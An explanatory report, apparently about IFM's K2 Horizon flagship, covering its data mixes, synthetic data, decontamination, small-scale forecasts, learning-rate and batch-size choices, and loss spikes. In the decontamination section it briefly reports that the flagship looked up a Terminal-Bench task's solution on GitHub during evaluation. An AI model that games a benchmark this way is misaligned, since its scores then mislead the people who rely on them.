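IFM prepared about 1.86 trillion tokens of multilingual text in 17 languages. French accounts for 753 billion and Arabic for 512 billion, together about two thirds of the total. The Arabic text is mainly the corpus used to train Jais, an earlier family of Arabic models. For most other languages, IFM used FineWeb2-HQ, a public dataset of the top 10% of web documents in each language, ranked by a quality score. Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together have only 17 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, so the flagship is probably much weaker in those languages.

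Arabic makes up a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. IFM built the tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new vocabulary entry. The choice of text determines which words get their own entries. IFM used about 25.2 GB of text, including 9.9 GB of English, 5.9 GB of Arabic and 4.2 GB of code.

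Arabic made up nearly a quarter of the tokenizer's training text, while all 17 languages together made up roughly 7% of the pre-training mix. A larger share in the tokenizer's text lets the model write Arabic words in fewer tokens, which saves computation and fits more text into the context window. The model's knowledge of Arabic depends on the pre-training text.

IFM's first tokenizer used more tokens than those of other open models to encode Python code and JSON, a common format for structured data, so IFM added more of both to the tokenizer's training text. The final version also splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits.

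### Text written by other models

Two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, generated nearly all of IFM's own synthetic data. The table lists the parts for which *K2-Horizon* gives token counts, except for one small code set.

| Generated text | Writer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to mathematics problems | Qwen3-32B | 800B |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | GPT-OSS-120B | 424B |
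| Study guides based on solutions | GPT-OSS-120B | 566B |
| Dialogues based on solutions | GPT-OSS-120B | 1,500B |
| Tutoring sessions between two copies of a model | GPT-OSS-120B | 38B |
| Programming tasks solved with reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 761B |
| Programming tasks with answers only | GPT-OSS-120B | 790B |
| Reasoning from the writing of those tasks | GPT-OSS-120B | 286B |
| Texts based on retrieved documents | GPT-OSS-120B | 3,180B |
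| Responses to instructions with checkable limits | GPT-OSS-120B | 44B |
| Conversations from K2-V2's fine-tuning data | mostly GPT-OSS-120B | 80B |

These add up to about 8.5 trillion tokens. GPT-OSS-120B generated roughly 90% of them, so the flagship learned much of its reasoning style from a single model.

**Mathematics.** IFM started with about 250 million distinct problems from openly licensed datasets. Both models solved them, and each document consists of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. IFM discarded solutions that didn't finish within 15,500 tokens.

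Questions about whether a large number is prime, or what its factors are, make up 4% of the problems in the collection but 59% of the Qwen3 solutions that exceeded this limit and 70% of the GPT-OSS ones. They look hard only because they take so long to work through. Programs that fill numbers into templates produced more than 80% of all the problems, and IFM thinks it could substantially improve the collection's quality and variety.

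IFM also found the models' reasoning monotonous and sometimes unnatural to read, so it had GPT-OSS rewrite Qwen3's solutions as study guides and as conversations in five styles, including debates and interviews. The rewrites contain more than twice as many tokens as the originals.

For the tutoring sessions, which are separate from the rewrites, IFM selected problems for which GPT-OSS had needed more than 8,192 tokens, removed those about primes, and kept 3.6 million. One copy of GPT-OSS then played a student who saw only the problem, and another played a teacher who also saw the answer but was told not to reveal it. The teacher asked questions until the student's solution was correct. To vary the sessions, IFM gave some teachers a random profession and hobbies, and changed how much reasoning the student and teacher did.

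Many of the 8.1 million sessions contain little tutoring. In a sample, the teacher accepted the student's first attempt 50% to 80% of the time. Teachers set to reason less produced longer exchanges, but IFM hasn't checked whether the students in those exchanges had made real mistakes or the teachers had failed to recognize correct work.

**Programming.** IFM had no comparable collection of programming problems, so it used GPT-OSS to write them. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to produce similar problems. IFM therefore assembled each request from randomly chosen parts: one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures, 20 to 30 lines of real Python code for inspiration, and settings such as difficulty, style and subject area.

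Twelve yes-or-no settings give 4,096 combinations, and 90 subject areas raise that to 368,640. All the settings together give 50.3 million combinations, or about 66 billion when the choice of algorithm is included. IFM made five passes through 57 million Python files, requesting one task per file each time, and had 259 million tasks left after filtering. On average, tasks about the same algorithm share only 1% of their five-word sequences.

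GPT-OSS then solved the tasks. IFM used the 100.7 million solutions of up to 15,500 tokens for pre-training and reserved 23.7 million longer ones for mid-training. Although IFM had varied its requests, 73% of the tasks still ended with "Good luck!", and IFM deleted the phrase.

**Texts based on retrieved documents.** The largest set is meant to expose the flagship model to kinds of writing that are rare on the web, such as weighing alternatives or planning within a budget. IFM built a search index of 994 million web documents, cut into 4 billion passages. It took questions from Quora and Natural Questions, a public dataset, and used a language model to write five deeper follow-up questions for each, which gave about 6 million questions.

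For each question, the search returned eight full documents. GPT-OSS then had to use them to write a prescribed type of text, such as a legal memorandum, a counterfactual argument or a project timeline. The general group had 58 genres and another had 47 modes of reasoning. There were also templates for planning and data science. In one variant, IFM also specified three attributes, such as mood, audience or level of factuality.

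This produced 1.1 billion texts, nearly 190 for every question in the pool. Because there are far fewer subjects than texts, much of the variety is in how the texts treat a subject.

**Instructions.** For the instruction set, IFM had GPT-OSS write essays, emails and other texts under limits that a program can check, such as a word count or a forbidden word, and kept 8.6 million responses that met every limit. IFM also reused 32.2 million conversations from K2-V2's fine-tuning data, rendered as plain text in many layouts so that the flagship wouldn't train on one template millions of times. The download page for both sets, IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, labels them as supervised fine-tuning data, although IFM used them in pre-training.

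### How much synthetic text the flagship read

IFM's figure of about 10 trillion synthetic tokens fits the 22-trillion-token corpus better than the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pre-train the flagship. The technical report is unclear about how many of these synthetic tokens the flagship was trained on. Its summary gives 10 trillion as the output of IFM's pipelines, but its outline of the flagship's development puts the same amount in pre-training, which would be two thirds of the flagship's pre-training tokens.

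The category shares give a lower figure. Behaviour texts, mathematical reasoning, code reasoning and instruction data make up 44.8% of the web-heavy mix, which is 9.8 trillion tokens for a model trained on 22 trillion and 6.8 trillion for the flagship. The extra mathematics in the final mix would raise the flagship's total to about 7 trillion.

That total excludes NVIDIA's rewritten web pages. If IFM sampled the web stock evenly, those pages would bring the flagship's total close to 10 trillion, but the other models' total would then be about 14 trillion. It is therefore safest to describe the flagship's total as about 7 trillion, plus an unknown amount of rewritten web text.

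### Measuring variety by compression

With trillions of generated tokens, nobody can read enough to notice every repeated pattern. IFM therefore used compression. A compressor such as the one behind ZIP files replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The measure is:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher compression ratio means less varied text. IFM wrote its own compressor, WZIP, which searches nearby text for short repeats and a much longer stretch of text for long repeats, so it can detect a stock paragraph that recurs in documents far apart in the data.

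IFM compressed its generated reasoning texts together in increasingly large batches and compared the results with those for real web pages and code. The compression ratio of natural text rises slowly as the batch grows, and text from the final pipeline followed almost the same trend. An earlier version of the pipeline, without the search index or the random attributes, produced noticeably more repetitive text.

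The published compression comparison is good evidence that retrieval and varied requests reduced repeated wording. It is weaker evidence that the content is varied, because two texts can make the same argument or mistake in different words and still compress poorly. IFM treats the compression ratio as a proxy for textual redundancy, to be used alongside other checks of coverage and quality. The comparison covers only the reasoning texts, not the rewritten mathematics, where about 2 trillion tokens restate existing solutions.

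### The case for unverified data

IFM did not check most of its synthetic text for correctness. The main exception is the instruction-following responses. In the rest, IFM did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. It removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished answers and endless loops.

IFM argues that a model learns from every token in a document, and that a mistake spoils only a few of them. If a document contains "2+2=5", the "5" is one wrong token, and the tokens around it remain useful. A solution with a wrong result may still contain thousands of tokens of sound algebra and notation. Discarding the solution loses all of them and makes the remaining data less varied.

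IFM's verified data gives some support to the last point. Of the prompts in the instruction set, 41.5% had a single limit, but such prompts accounted for about half of the responses that passed the check. Responses to easy prompts pass more often, so verification shifts a dataset towards easy material. (IFM later corrected this by removing duplicates.)

The argument is strongest when mistakes are random. Suppose the right token in some context is R, and the writer puts a wrong token W there a fraction ε of the time. The average training loss in that context is:

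loss = −(1 − ε) log p(R) − ε log p(W)

This is lowest when the model gives W a probability of exactly ε. If the writer is wrong 5% of the time, the model learns to give the right token a probability of 95% and W 5%, so the mistakes do little harm.

But ε can vary greatly between contexts. A writer that is wrong 5% of the time overall may be wrong every time about one theorem. A model trained on its text would then learn the error as the only answer. One model generated about 90% of the counted text, so there were few competing versions to offset its consistent mistakes.

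Rewriting makes the problem of incorrect solutions worse. When Qwen3 solved a problem incorrectly, GPT-OSS could repeat the error in both a study guide and a dialogue based on that solution. What IFM calls a "few wrong tokens" then appear in several documents, and the study guide may leave out the hesitation and rechecking that would have warned a reader.

The argument also works less well for facts than for mathematics. A long calculation with one slip still contains many correct steps, but if a sentence gives the wrong date for a battle, the main thing to learn from it is wrong. IFM does not describe checking whether the texts based on retrieved documents followed their sources, and it deliberately varied the level of factuality in some texts.

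IFM cites its pre-trained model's strong mathematics scores as a sign that the solutions work well as training data. The scores do suggest that errors in the solutions did no great damage in mathematics. But IFM reports no pre-training comparison of filtered and unfiltered solutions, so it is unclear whether filtered data would have worked better. A small comparison would have been feasible, since at least 8.1 million of the problems came with reference answers. In the last phase of its later agent training, IFM returned to attempts it knew to be correct, so it evidently sees some value in verification.

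### Removing benchmark questions

A model that has read a test's questions and answers in training can score well without having the ability the test measures. IFM searched its training data for such overlaps with decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, in four steps:

1. It split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there was one, a passage to read.
2. It looked in the training documents for any run of eight tokens that also occurs in a benchmark item. The tool's default is five, which would flag more chance matches.
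3. It extended each match as far as the two texts agreed and scored the overlap. Rare phrases counted for more than common ones, and short items had to match more closely.
4. It removed the whole document if the score reached 0.85.

IFM scanned the corpus for text from 208 benchmarks but removed documents only for 18 on which it reports results. It counted 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, a tiny part of the billions in the corpus. The knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. The instruction data and the Arabic corpus, still in progress at the time of the count, added another 8,462 documents.

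IFM started training the flagship before all the data pipelines were ready, and the technical report gives no date for the removal of contaminated documents. It is therefore unclear whether all of them were removed before they could be used to train the flagship.

IFM acknowledges that the method also misses paraphrased or translated questions. This matters more for K2 Horizon than for a model trained on natural text, because IFM's rewriting pipelines paraphrase their source material. If a benchmark problem was among the 250 million mathematics problems, the search could catch the original but miss the dialogue based on it. IFM reduced this risk by using only the training portion of each source dataset that had one.

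The 18 benchmarks are mostly established tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming tasks, such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval+. IFM's launch table for the flagship also has 18 rows, but only GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, appears in both. The search found no copies of GPQA Diamond questions.

IFM reports no matches or removals for the other 17 launch results. Leaked text would probably help most on tests with fixed questions and answers, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and least on agentic tasks that require long work with live tools. Solutions to agentic tasks can also leak, though. While auditing the flagship on Terminal-Bench 2.1, IFM caught it finding the solution to one task on GitHub, and developers collect code for pre-training from sites like GitHub.

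## Small-scale experiments behind the training recipe

IFM pre-trained the flagship only once, so it had to choose the data mix and the main training settings in advance. It chose them mostly by training much smaller models and comparing their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

### Three candidate data mixes

IFM built three mixes from the same sources. They differ mainly in how much web text they give up for mathematics and for instruction data in the style of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *K2-Horizon* gives these shares of training tokens:

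| Category | Web-heavy | Math-heavy | SFT-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Behaviour texts | 16.4% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| Source code | 13.4% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Code reasoning | 11.6% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Multilingual text | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SFT and instruction data | 4.1% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

IFM trained a 1.5B model on each mix and averaged its scores on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming tasks. The SFT-heavy model scored highest, at 40.5, and the web-heavy model lowest, at 36.6. The SFT-heavy model also led at every checkpoint IFM tested.

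IFM nevertheless chose the web-heavy mix. It expected SFT and mathematical data to help small models quickly and then stop helping, while web text would benefit models with more capacity. To test this without training large models, it forecast their scores in two stages.

**Stage 1: from small runs to the loss of a large model.** For each mix, IFM trained 33 models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The shortest run used 0.36 billion tokens and the longest 59 billion. IFM measured each model's loss on several validation sets, which are texts kept out of training, and expressed it in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. For each mix and validation set, it then fitted a formula linking the loss L to the number of parameters P and training tokens D. IFM used one of two forms, log-linear or additive in the logarithms of P and D. A log-linear law looks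 like this:

log L = a − b log P − c log D

IFM fitted a, b and c to the small runs, then put in the sizes of three planned dense models (3.6B, 7.0B and 31.2B parameters) and 20 trillion tokens.

**Stage 2: from loss to benchmark scores.** For each benchmark, IFM fitted a weighted sum of 11 losses:

score = w₀ + w₁L₁ + … + w₁₁L₁₁

Ten of these are losses on validation sets. The other is the model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions, which IFM treats as an easily computed sign of whether the model knows the answer. A model that is confidently wrong would also have a low loss. IFM used Lasso, a fitting method that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The data came from earlier mix experiments with models of up to 7B parameters, none of which used the three candidate mixes.

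| Mix | 1.5B, measured | 7.0B, forecast | 31.2B, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Math-heavy | between the other two | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| SFT-heavy | 40.5 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The forecast at 31.2B reversed the order, with the web-heavy mix first on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. On the other two, the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the math-heavy mix came first and the web-heavy mix last.

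### How far the mix forecast can be trusted

The largest forecast is for a model with about 20 times as many parameters as any in the Stage 1 runs, trained on about 340 times as many tokens, which takes roughly 7,000 times as much computation. Small errors in the fit grow when extrapolated this far. In the log-linear formula, an error of 0.005 in c would change the forecast loss by about 3% through the token count alone. The formula also has no floor on the loss, but no model can remove all the unpredictability in text, so at some scale the formula must forecast losses that are too low.

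The forecasts don't fit IFM's explanation very well either. If web text helps because larger models can absorb more of it, the web-heavy mix's lead should grow with model size. Yet its forecast lead over the SFT-heavy mix is 2.2 points at 3.6B, 2.3 at 7.0B and 2.3 at 31.2B. IFM takes this as reassurance that the ranking doesn't depend on the target size. But it also means nearly all of the reversal happens between the measured 1.5B models and the smallest forecast model. The much larger number of training tokens could explain that, as could a bias in the forecasting method. A simple check would be to forecast the 1.5B models' scores and see whether the SFT-heavy mix comes out 3.9 points ahead, as measured, but IFM reports no such check.

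It also reports no full-size run on either rejected mix, so the reversal remains a forecast. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually justify such choices with one good large model, without training the alternative. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes of up to 1B parameters. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that was better at 150M was also better at 1B. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than this single-size comparison for the same amount of computation.

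Other studies also found stable rankings among small models. *Olmix* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.9 between the rankings of mixes at 30M and 1B parameters. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found that rankings on a given validation set barely changed between 83M and 1.6B. These results make a reversal somewhat surprising, but they only cover models up to the size where IFM's forecasts begin, and both studies compared losses rather than benchmark scores.

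Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) provide the best outside support for IFM in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. Their fitted law predicts that as models grow, the best mix has more knowledge text and less mathematics and code, which broadly matches the direction of IFM's forecast. They also tested the law at full size by training 55B mixture-of-experts models on their mix and on rival mixes. Their mix averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, against 51.4% for a mix chosen on small models with no allowance for size. However, they extrapolated only about eightfold in model size, and they linked loss to scores with an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the lowest and highest possible scores, where IFM used a straight line.

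Repetition is another common reason small mix experiments mislead. A small dataset that lasts through a short run may repeat many times in a long one, which lowers its value. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tried to predict the best share of web text for a 1.17B model from runs with a sixteenth of the tokens, and missed by 85 percentage points. When they also shrank the datasets so that the number of repetitions matched those in the full run, they missed by 10 percentage points.

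IFM's small runs would not have shown this effect either. Even the longest would have used only about 1% of the instruction data that IFM lists, while 20 trillion tokens of the SFT-heavy mix would have repeated that data about 3.5 times. But the effect supports IFM's decision against the SFT-heavy mix, and it is probably small, since earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that up to about four repetitions are as good as new text.

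Training settings can also affect which data looks best. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125M model on two versions of the same web dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version performed better. IFM does not describe tuning the settings separately for each mix.

The web-heavy mix was a reasonable choice, but the evidence for it is weak, especially against the math-heavy mix, which trails by only 0.7 points at 31.2B. The choice may not have mattered much, because IFM says its largest gains came from new and varied data rather than from tuning the mix.

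The case is even weaker for the flagship because IFM made the forecasts for dense models, none of the 13 benchmarks involves agentic work, and nearly half of the flagship's pre-training used the initial mix.

### Learning rate: larger models take smaller steps

The learning rate, η, controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If it's too high, training becomes unstable, and if it's too low, the model learns slowly. IFM tried a range of rates on dense models of different sizes and found that the best one fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters N, not counting embeddings:

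η = k / √N

This agrees with theory. At a fixed depth, the parameter count grows with the square of the model's width, so 1/√N is proportional to 1/width. A standard method for transferring settings from narrow models to wide ones also scales the learning rate in proportion to 1/width.

With N in billions, the other five K2 Horizon models have values of k between 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, with an average of 8.1 × 10⁻⁴. The flagship has 23.59 billion active parameters, and dividing the average k by the square root of 23.59 (4.86) gives a rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. IFM used 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 16% lower, which makes the flagship's k the smallest of the six, at 6.8 × 10⁻⁴.

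The result depends heavily on counting only active parameters. With the flagship's 376 billion total parameters, the same rule would give a learning rate of about 0.4 × 10⁻⁴, a quarter as high. IFM therefore needed to know whether adding experts that stay idle for most tokens changes the best learning rate.

Six-layer mixture-of-experts models with a width of 256 were trained to test whether total parameter count sets the best learning rate. Two experts processed each token, while the number available rose from 4 to 128. If total parameter count set the best rate, it should have fallen about fivefold over that range. The best rates instead varied between 3.16 × 10⁻³ and 10 × 10⁻³ with no steady trend, and the model with 128 experts had the same best rate as a dense model, 7.5 × 10⁻³.

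This is fairly good evidence for counting only active parameters. The test went beyond the flagship's sparsity, since 2 experts out of 128 is a smaller fraction than 8 out of 192. But the results were noisy, and IFM changed the batch size and training length along with the number of experts, which could have hidden a modest trend. The flagship is also 24 times as wide as the test models and has ten times as many layers.

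The square-root rule also doesn't account for training length. IFM fitted it with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, then used it for models trained on 640 to 5,800 tokens per active parameter. Other researchers have found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer.

### Batch size: a small test halves the target

The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Large batches let a developer spread the work over more chips, but beyond some point they waste data. IFM first aimed for 67 million tokens, close to the 63 million that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on a similar amount of data.

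IFM tested this target on dense models that had 61 layers, like the flagship, but widths of only 512, 640 and 768. It scaled the batch down with the square root of the number of training tokens, then compared that batch size with one about half as large. For each combination, it tried nine learning rates and kept the best. The table shows how much the smaller batch lowered the loss.

| Width | Scaled-down batch | Reduction in training loss | Reduction in validation loss |
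|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.4M tokens | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 640 | 1.7M tokens | 5.1% | −0.1% (loss rose) |
| 768 | 2.1M tokens | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Based on these results, IFM halved the flagship's target to 34 million tokens. The validation figures show only a slight benefit, and they are the better guide because they measure performance on text outside the training data. IFM also doesn't explain why the improvement differs between the two columns. If a model reads each text only once, its training batches are new to it as well, so the two losses should improve by similar amounts.

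The square-root scaling came from *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a Cerebras study that distinguishes two batch sizes. At the critical batch size, a model needs twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given loss. This batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. The optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, grows more slowly, with roughly the 0.4 power of that number.

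This difference matters because IFM extrapolated so far. Judging by its batch sizes, the test runs used about 7 to 15 billion tokens, at least 1,000 times fewer than the flagship. If the halved batches were optimal in the tests, scaling them up with the 0.4th power would give the flagship a batch of about 17 million tokens rather than 34 million. IFM tested only two batch sizes per model, so it can't tell where the optimum was. A batch of 34 million tokens may still be sensible, because it halves the number of steps, which allows faster training.

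### Weight decay and the AdamW timescale

AdamW, the algorithm that updated the flagship's parameters, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This shrinkage is called weight decay. If θ is a parameter and u is the update calculated from the latest batches, then:

θ_new = (1 − ηλ) θ_old − ηu

The weight-decay coefficient λ and the learning rate η together determine how quickly old updates fade. After k steps, (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of an update remains, which is about 37% when k = 1/(ηλ). Dividing that number of steps by the total, T, gives the AdamW timescale:

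τ = 1 / (ηλT)

For the flagship, η is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, λ is 0.073 and T is 450,000 steps. An update therefore fades to 37% of its original size after about 98,000 steps, and τ = 98,000 / 450,000, or about 0.22.

By this measure, less than 9% of an update from the first phase of pre-training remained at the end of the second, 240,000 steps later. This suggests that the second phase's data mix mattered more. It doesn't mean that the flagship forgot most of the first phase, since later updates build on what the model has already learned.

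Bergsma and colleagues found that the best timescale gets shorter as the number of tokens per parameter rises, roughly in proportion to 1 over the square root of that number. If IFM had applied this rule to all six models, the last column below would be constant.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | τ | τ × √(tokens per active parameter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5,710 | 0.021 | 1.6 |
| 3.7B | 5,810 | 0.038 | 2.9 |
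| 7B | 3,160 | 0.051 | 2.8 |
| 32B | 680 | 0.101 | 2.6 |
| 36B-A4B | 4,700 | 0.038 | 2.6 |
| 375B-A23B | 640 | 0.217 | 5.5 |

The four models that share the 22-trillion-token corpus follow the rule closely, but the flagship's timescale is about twice as long as theirs would imply. To match them, it would have needed a weight decay of about 0.14 to 0.15 instead of 0.073. *K2-Horizon* gives no reason for the difference.

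The effect on the loss was probably small. When Bergsma and colleagues tuned the weight decay of a 111M model, its loss fell only from 2.810 to 2.805. But they trained dense models and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training, while IFM kept the flagship's learning rate at its peak.

### What carries over to a 375B model

Some patterns found in small experiments do hold at much larger scales. Bergsma and colleagues fitted their timescale rule to small runs, and it still worked on runs that used 1,000 times as much computation. The flagship's pre-training used roughly 1,000 times as much computation as their 3.3B check run. Even with that difference in scale, small experiments can narrow the range of sensible settings and rule out large mistakes, such as basing the learning rate on total parameters.

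The small-scale experiments can't show how the settings work together at full size. None of IFM's reported tests combined the flagship's width, its 58 mixture-of-experts layers and hundreds of thousands of steps at the peak learning rate. A setting can look safe for a few thousand steps and still make training unstable much later, so only the full run could test its stability.

A bad data mix is harder to detect than a bad learning rate. If the learning rate is far too high, the loss jumps and engineers can step in. But a model trained on the second-best mix may learn smoothly and score well, with nothing to show that another mix would have done better.

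IFM could have tested its forecast without training a second flagship. Training a 3.7B model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2% of the computation used to pre-train the flagship. Two such runs, one on the web-heavy mix and one on the SFT-heavy mix, would have used 34 times as many tokens as the longest Stage 1 run and might have shown whether the web-heavy mix was catching up.

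## Logs and checkpoint scores from the full training run

The flagship's training run reached its planned length with the settings IFM had chosen using small models, but it was much less stable than most of the smaller K2 Horizon runs. In pre-training alone, IFM rewound it 40 times, each time by more than 250 steps. *K2-Horizon* reports these failures in detail, along with the model's scores after each stage of mid-training.

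### Tokens and computation

| Stage | Sequence length | Steps | Tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | 8k | 210,000 | 7.05T | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pre-training, phase 2 | 8k | 240,000 | 8.05T | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training, stage 1 | 32k | 32,500 | 1.09T | falls to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training, stage 2 | 128k | 15,000 | 0.50T | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training, stage 3 | 512k | 3,500 | 0.12T | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
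| Mid-training, stage 4 | 512k | 6,000 | 0.20T | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| **Total** | | **507,000** | **17.01T** | |

Every step used a batch of 33.6 million tokens, so as sequences got longer, the number per batch fell from 4,096 in pre-training to 64 in the last two stages.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two for running the model and four for working out how to adjust it:

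6 × 23.59 billion × 17.01 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

Including the embeddings, as vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B* does, would raise this figure to 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same rule, training the dense K2-V2 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so K2 Horizon 375B had used roughly 40% as much compute by this point.

The rule counts only multiplication by parameters. It omits the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, which increase with sequence length. Based on the flagship's dimensions, these comparisons add at most 13% to the operations per token at a length of 8k. At 512k, they could take eight times as many operations as the parameter multiplications. Over the whole run, they could add 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 40% of them in the two 512k stages, which had only 2% of the tokens. These figures are upper limits because training software can skip comparisons between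 unrelated documents in the same sequence.

The estimate also excludes the training that IFM discarded after failures, the small experiments, post-training and the generation of trillions of synthetic tokens.

IFM trained the model on servers with eight H200 chips each but doesn't say how many servers it used. It plots the length of each stage on a timeline but states the flagship's durations only for post-training. That took 13.3 days, with 4.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for fine-tuning. As a rough guide to the rest, 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 chips three months if each chip sustained 300 trillion operations per second, about 30% of its rated peak.

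### Splitting the model across chips

Training needs far more memory than running the finished model. IFM kept a four-byte master copy of every parameter. Each parameter also needs a gradient, which is the adjustment calculated from the current batch, and two running averages that AdamW uses to set the size of its steps. At four bytes each, these four values take 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.1 TB for the flagship, which would fill 43 H200 chips before they processed any text.

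IFM gave each of the eight chips in a server a slice of the attention matrices and an eighth of the routed experts in each layer. Tokens moved between chips to reach their experts but stayed within the server, where the connections are fastest.

IFM used fully sharded data parallelism across servers. Different servers processed different sequences, but none stored the whole model. The chips fetched the parameters of one layer at a time from the other servers, used them and released the memory. This added communication, which the software overlapped with calculation. For 512k-token sequences, IFM also split each sequence into four chunks of 131,072 tokens and gave them to different groups of chips, which exchanged keys and values so that later chunks could attend to earlier ones.

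Hardware faults are routine with so many chips. IFM saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and after a fault its software automatically restarted the run from the latest valid one.

### The change of data and the constant learning rate

When IFM switched to the updated data mix, it kept the phase 1 weights but discarded the optimizer state (AdamW's running averages). This lost little useful information because, at IFM's settings, the averages mostly reflect the last 10 to 20 steps. The first few steps after the reset are risky because AdamW has too few gradients for reliable averages, so IFM started phase 2 at a ten-thousandth of the normal learning rate and raised it back to the peak over 1,000 steps.

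The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, then fell to 0.98 by the end of pre-training. The phase 2 mix had more web text, which is harder to predict, so its higher loss doesn't mean the model got worse.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training so that the parameters settle. IFM instead kept the flagship's learning rate at its peak and averaged the weights of four checkpoints, saved 1,500 steps apart at the end of phase 2. The idea is that large steps make the parameters bounce around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of the bouncing. If each checkpoint were the same solution plus independent noise with variance σ², the average of four would have variance σ²/4. The actual benefit is probably smaller because the checkpoints are likely to share much of their error. They span only 4,500 steps, while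 the flagship's updates take about 98,000 steps to fade.

IFM applied the conventional decay in the first stage of mid-training, raising the learning rate back to its peak and then lowering it steadily to a tenth of that. *K2-Horizon* does not compare the averaged weights with a single checkpoint, so it is unclear how much the averaging helped.

### How IFM detected loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Many last only a few steps and go away without intervention, but *K2-V2* reports that wide spikes sometimes hurt a model's performance on later tests. They can also waste a lot of training. LLM360 published checkpoints from two major spikes in an earlier K2 model, and the first spike lasted about 34 checkpoints.

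For the flagship, a monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes. If the loss was above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 on at least one of them, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the problem. These thresholds suit phase 1, when the loss was around 0.9, but they would have needed adjusting for phase 2, when the normal loss was above 0.97.

To count spikes afterwards, IFM used a measure that adapts to the level of the loss:

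z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and its running median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

This is a sensitive test. In one of IFM's phase 1 examples, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15. A rise of 0.06 would therefore have counted as a spike at that point. Even so, normally distributed noise would cross the threshold only about once in 3.5 million steps, so most of the recorded spikes were probably real disturbances.

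### Spikes and rollbacks

IFM calls a rewind of at most 250 steps a restart and a longer one a rollback. Both leave an abandoned branch of training. In the table, "accepted" spikes are those on the path that led to the final model, and "erased" spikes are those on abandoned branches.

| Run | Steps | Accepted spikes | Erased spikes | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
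|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Flagship, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 13.8 |
| Flagship, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 4.6 |

The flagship had the highest rollback rate in both phases, although its rate fell considerably in phase 2. Of its 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The longest went back 4,217 steps and discarded about 140 billion tokens of training. IFM doesn't give the total number of discarded steps.

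The final model still went through 154 accepted spikes. At least half of the phase 1 spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but some were severe, and the largest z was about 950.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint often resolved loss spikes. At step 84,114 of phase 1, the loss began to climb from about 0.9. It reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. IFM resumed from step 82,001, and the new branch passed through the same stretch without a spike.

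### The repeated failure near step 199,500

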